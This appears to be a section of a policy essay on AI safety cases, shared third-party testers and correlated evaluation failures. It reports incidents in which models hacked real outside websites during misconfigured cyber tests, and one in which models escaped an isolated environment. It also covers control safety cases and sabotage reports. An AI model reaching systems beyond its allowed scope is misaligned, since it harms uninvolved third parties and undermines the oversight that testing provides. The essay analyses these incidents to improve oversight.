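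### Safety-case templates

*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) applies the safety case, long used in aviation and the military, to AI models' hacking abilities. The case starts from the claim that a model lacks the abilities needed to create an unacceptable cyber risk. The company describes how someone might use the model to cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for those attacks, decides how to run the tests, and links the results to the original claim.

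For example, a company might worry that its model could help a novice break into a hospital's network. It could give the model good tools and many attempts to break into a simulated network. If the model always fails, the company argues that the model could not help much with the real attack. A reviewer can then question each step, for instance by asking whether the simulated network was harder to break into than a real hospital's.

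Companies that copy only this structure can still differ in their analysis, but if they also copy the list of possible attacks, every case will omit the same ones. These omissions would be hard to notice because each case would still contain test results specific to its own model.

Later work has moved towards claims that are more specific to each company. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) concerns a company's internal AI agent, which might try to leak sensitive data. The company has to show that its controls would stop the agent if it tried, and that they work at least as well in daily use as in the test. That argument depends on the company's own network and monitoring, so a rival's version would not apply.

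In 2025, Anthropic published a full report of this general kind on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, and METR reviewed it. Companies don't seem to share a template for their finished safety cases, so it is too early to say whether a shared template would make those cases alike.

The 2024 template may also suit today's models less well. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers, said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that most leading models could easily exploit one poorly protected website. A company could still argue that its model cannot carry out certain difficult attacks, but a general claim of inability would be hard to defend.

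### One contractor and four developers

Irregular was commenting on a real website because models had entered it during the firm's tests. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported that a model had gained access to outside systems during tests involving Irregular. Anthropic was the first to connect such incidents with the firm, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Meta followed on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

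These incidents are separate from the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In Irregular's tests, the models already had internet access.

According to Irregular, the models were supposed to attack a fictional company inside a simulated network, but the company's name happened to match a real web address and the environment had unintended internet access. In a small number of runs, models attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also said that it had fixed the problem before the first disclosure, had notified the affected parties, and had no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' own systems.

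Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the four companies' reports should not count as four independent pieces of evidence, because they stem from one badly configured test environment. That is mainly a failure to manage a supplier, whereas four separate losses of control would suggest something about the models. The reports do still show that models from different companies will behave similarly in the same faulty environment.

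Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described three incidents in three scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. All three had unintended internet access. A better check on fictional names would have addressed only one of Anthropic's incidents, while closing the internet connection would have prevented all three.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that either could have caught it by checking the internet connections beforehand or reading the logs more carefully. The earliest of its three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

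Anthropic uses outside testers partly because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. This is a good reason to hire a contractor, but if competitors hire the same one, each company's tests may become more varied while the industry relies on fewer methods.

A common supplier made the correction easier because Irregular could disable the affected test for everyone. It told the relevant developers in late July. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the firm had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them.

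The public learned much more slowly. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the firm declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later explained that it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements. A contractor has to respect its customers' confidentiality, but other testing firms could have used an earlier warning to check their own environments.

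At least one other tester had a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had given AI agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against people outside the test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing around the start of October. Testers that share no equipment can evidently still adopt the same risky practice. When a tester that several developers rely on has to stop, those developers all lose part of their outside scrutiny at once.

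### How often would every company miss the same hazard?

Suppose five companies test their models for the same hazard, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same method, and it has a 10% chance of missing the hazard, the chance that all five miss it is one in ten. The average number of companies that miss the hazard is 0.5 in both cases.

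| Arrangement | Average number of misses | At least one company misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods, each missing 10% | 0.5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| One shared method missing 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| One better shared method missing 5% | 0.25 | 5% | 5% |
| The better shared method, plus an independent check by each company that misses half the time | 0.125 | 4.8% | 0.16% |

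The shared method is better if a single company's mistake could cause a catastrophe, because it reduces the chance that at least one company misses the hazard from 41% to 10%. Independent methods are better if one company's discovery protects the others, because at least one company will almost certainly find the hazard. For that protection to work, the company has to warn its competitors, and they have to act on the warning. Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face report suggests that this can happen.

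Improving the shared method to a 5% miss rate halves the average number of misses, but all five companies still fail together 5% of the time. In the last row of the table, each company keeps the shared method and adds its own check, which catches only half of what the shared method misses. If these checks fail for different reasons, the chance that all five companies fail drops from 5% to 0.05 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.16%.

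This problem can arise even when methods differ. Suppose each company still misses the hazard 10% of the time, but a tenth of those misses come from a fault they all share. That fault alone makes all five miss the hazard 1% of the time, a thousand times as often as if their methods were fully independent. The shared cooling supply in the earlier reactor example had the same effect.

Researchers have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers who choose from the same applicants. They showed that employers can make worse choices overall if they all use the same algorithm, even when it ranks applicants more accurately than any one employer would. An employer who judges applicants separately may recognise a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low, and employers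 lose that second opinion when they all use the same ranking.

This result shows that improving each decision separately can make the combined result worse, but it does not carry over directly to safety tests, because AI companies are not competing for the same applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is a closer comparison. It tested whether systems built from shared components fail the same individuals, and found that sharing training data reliably made their failures more alike. AI companies could have the same problem if their different testers all draw on one set of tasks.

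Safety researchers often recommend several layers of protection. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The calculation above shows why the holes have to be in different places. Three tests based on the same assumption give a company less protection than three tests based on different assumptions.

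### Why common methods are still attractive

Models from different companies have much the same abilities, so many of the same tests suit them all. If each company used its own test, a low score might mean its model was safer or only that its test was harder. Irregular had run the same scenario on several leading models, so it could tell that exploiting the poorly protected site was not unusual for such models.

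Expertise is also scarce. Irregular says that it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. A company that had to build all of its own scenarios would probably run fewer and might make mistakes that an experienced contractor had already corrected. Like small food businesses, AI companies without a common method may use a worse one or none.

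Some safety rules can be the same everywhere. For example, a test that does not need internet access should not have it, whoever built the model. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Containment standards could have helped in this case, because the failure was fairly basic and preventing it did not require a detailed understanding of any one model.

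The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, from technical controls to public reporting. One is to check that monitoring works. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. This assumption is useful for all of them, but each organisation still has to identify its own weak points.

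### What auditors and embedded evaluators would examine

Illinois is to require independent audits from 2028, and California is planning a registry of auditors. A registry can help companies find qualified auditors, but it does not determine how closely those auditors examine a company's reasoning. Auditors who want to protect themselves from criticism may settle on one standard list of questions, and companies would then write their documents to answer those questions.

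A typical checklist might ask whether a company uses outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google could all have answered yes while their models had internet access. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to check the connection, read some of the test logs, or ask how the company knew that the environment was closed. A checklist could include these checks, as long as it required the auditor to see evidence rather than accept a general assurance.

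If an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a vague framework is easier to satisfy than a precise one. For example, an auditor could have compared a test result with xAI's old limit on dishonesty, but would have much less to check in the general criteria that replaced it.

Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company for months could see which test results worried its staff, which objections managers overruled, and whether the published safety argument matches the one used in meetings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

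How much outside reviewers find will depend on their access, their independence and their freedom to choose what to investigate. One possible model is the outside review of the Irregular incidents that Anthropic has discussed with METR. Anthropic said that METR would have access to all the transcripts and could run samples on the relevant models. With that access, a reviewer could reconstruct what happened instead of checking whether the company had a procedure for it.

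Few organisations can serve as embedded evaluators, and they may bring the same ideas to every company. METR is a strong candidate because it has already worked on frameworks and reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. But if METR worked at every company, they could all miss a danger that it had overlooked. Two evaluators with different methods would cost more, but they could compare findings to see what each had missed.

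Better records would also help limit shared failures. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argued that customers should be able to find out, months later, whether a configuration error affected their tests. That requires a record of which version of the test ran, how the tester configured it and who approved it. A regulator could use the same records to see how many companies depended on the same contractor or set of tasks.

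The European AI Office is well placed to do this, because the companies covered by the Code's safety chapter send it their Model Reports. It could assign some staff to review a single subject across all the reports, as American bank regulators do with living wills. Those staff might be most useful if they asked which parts of each company's analysis would still hold if the shared forecast or test turned out to be wrong.
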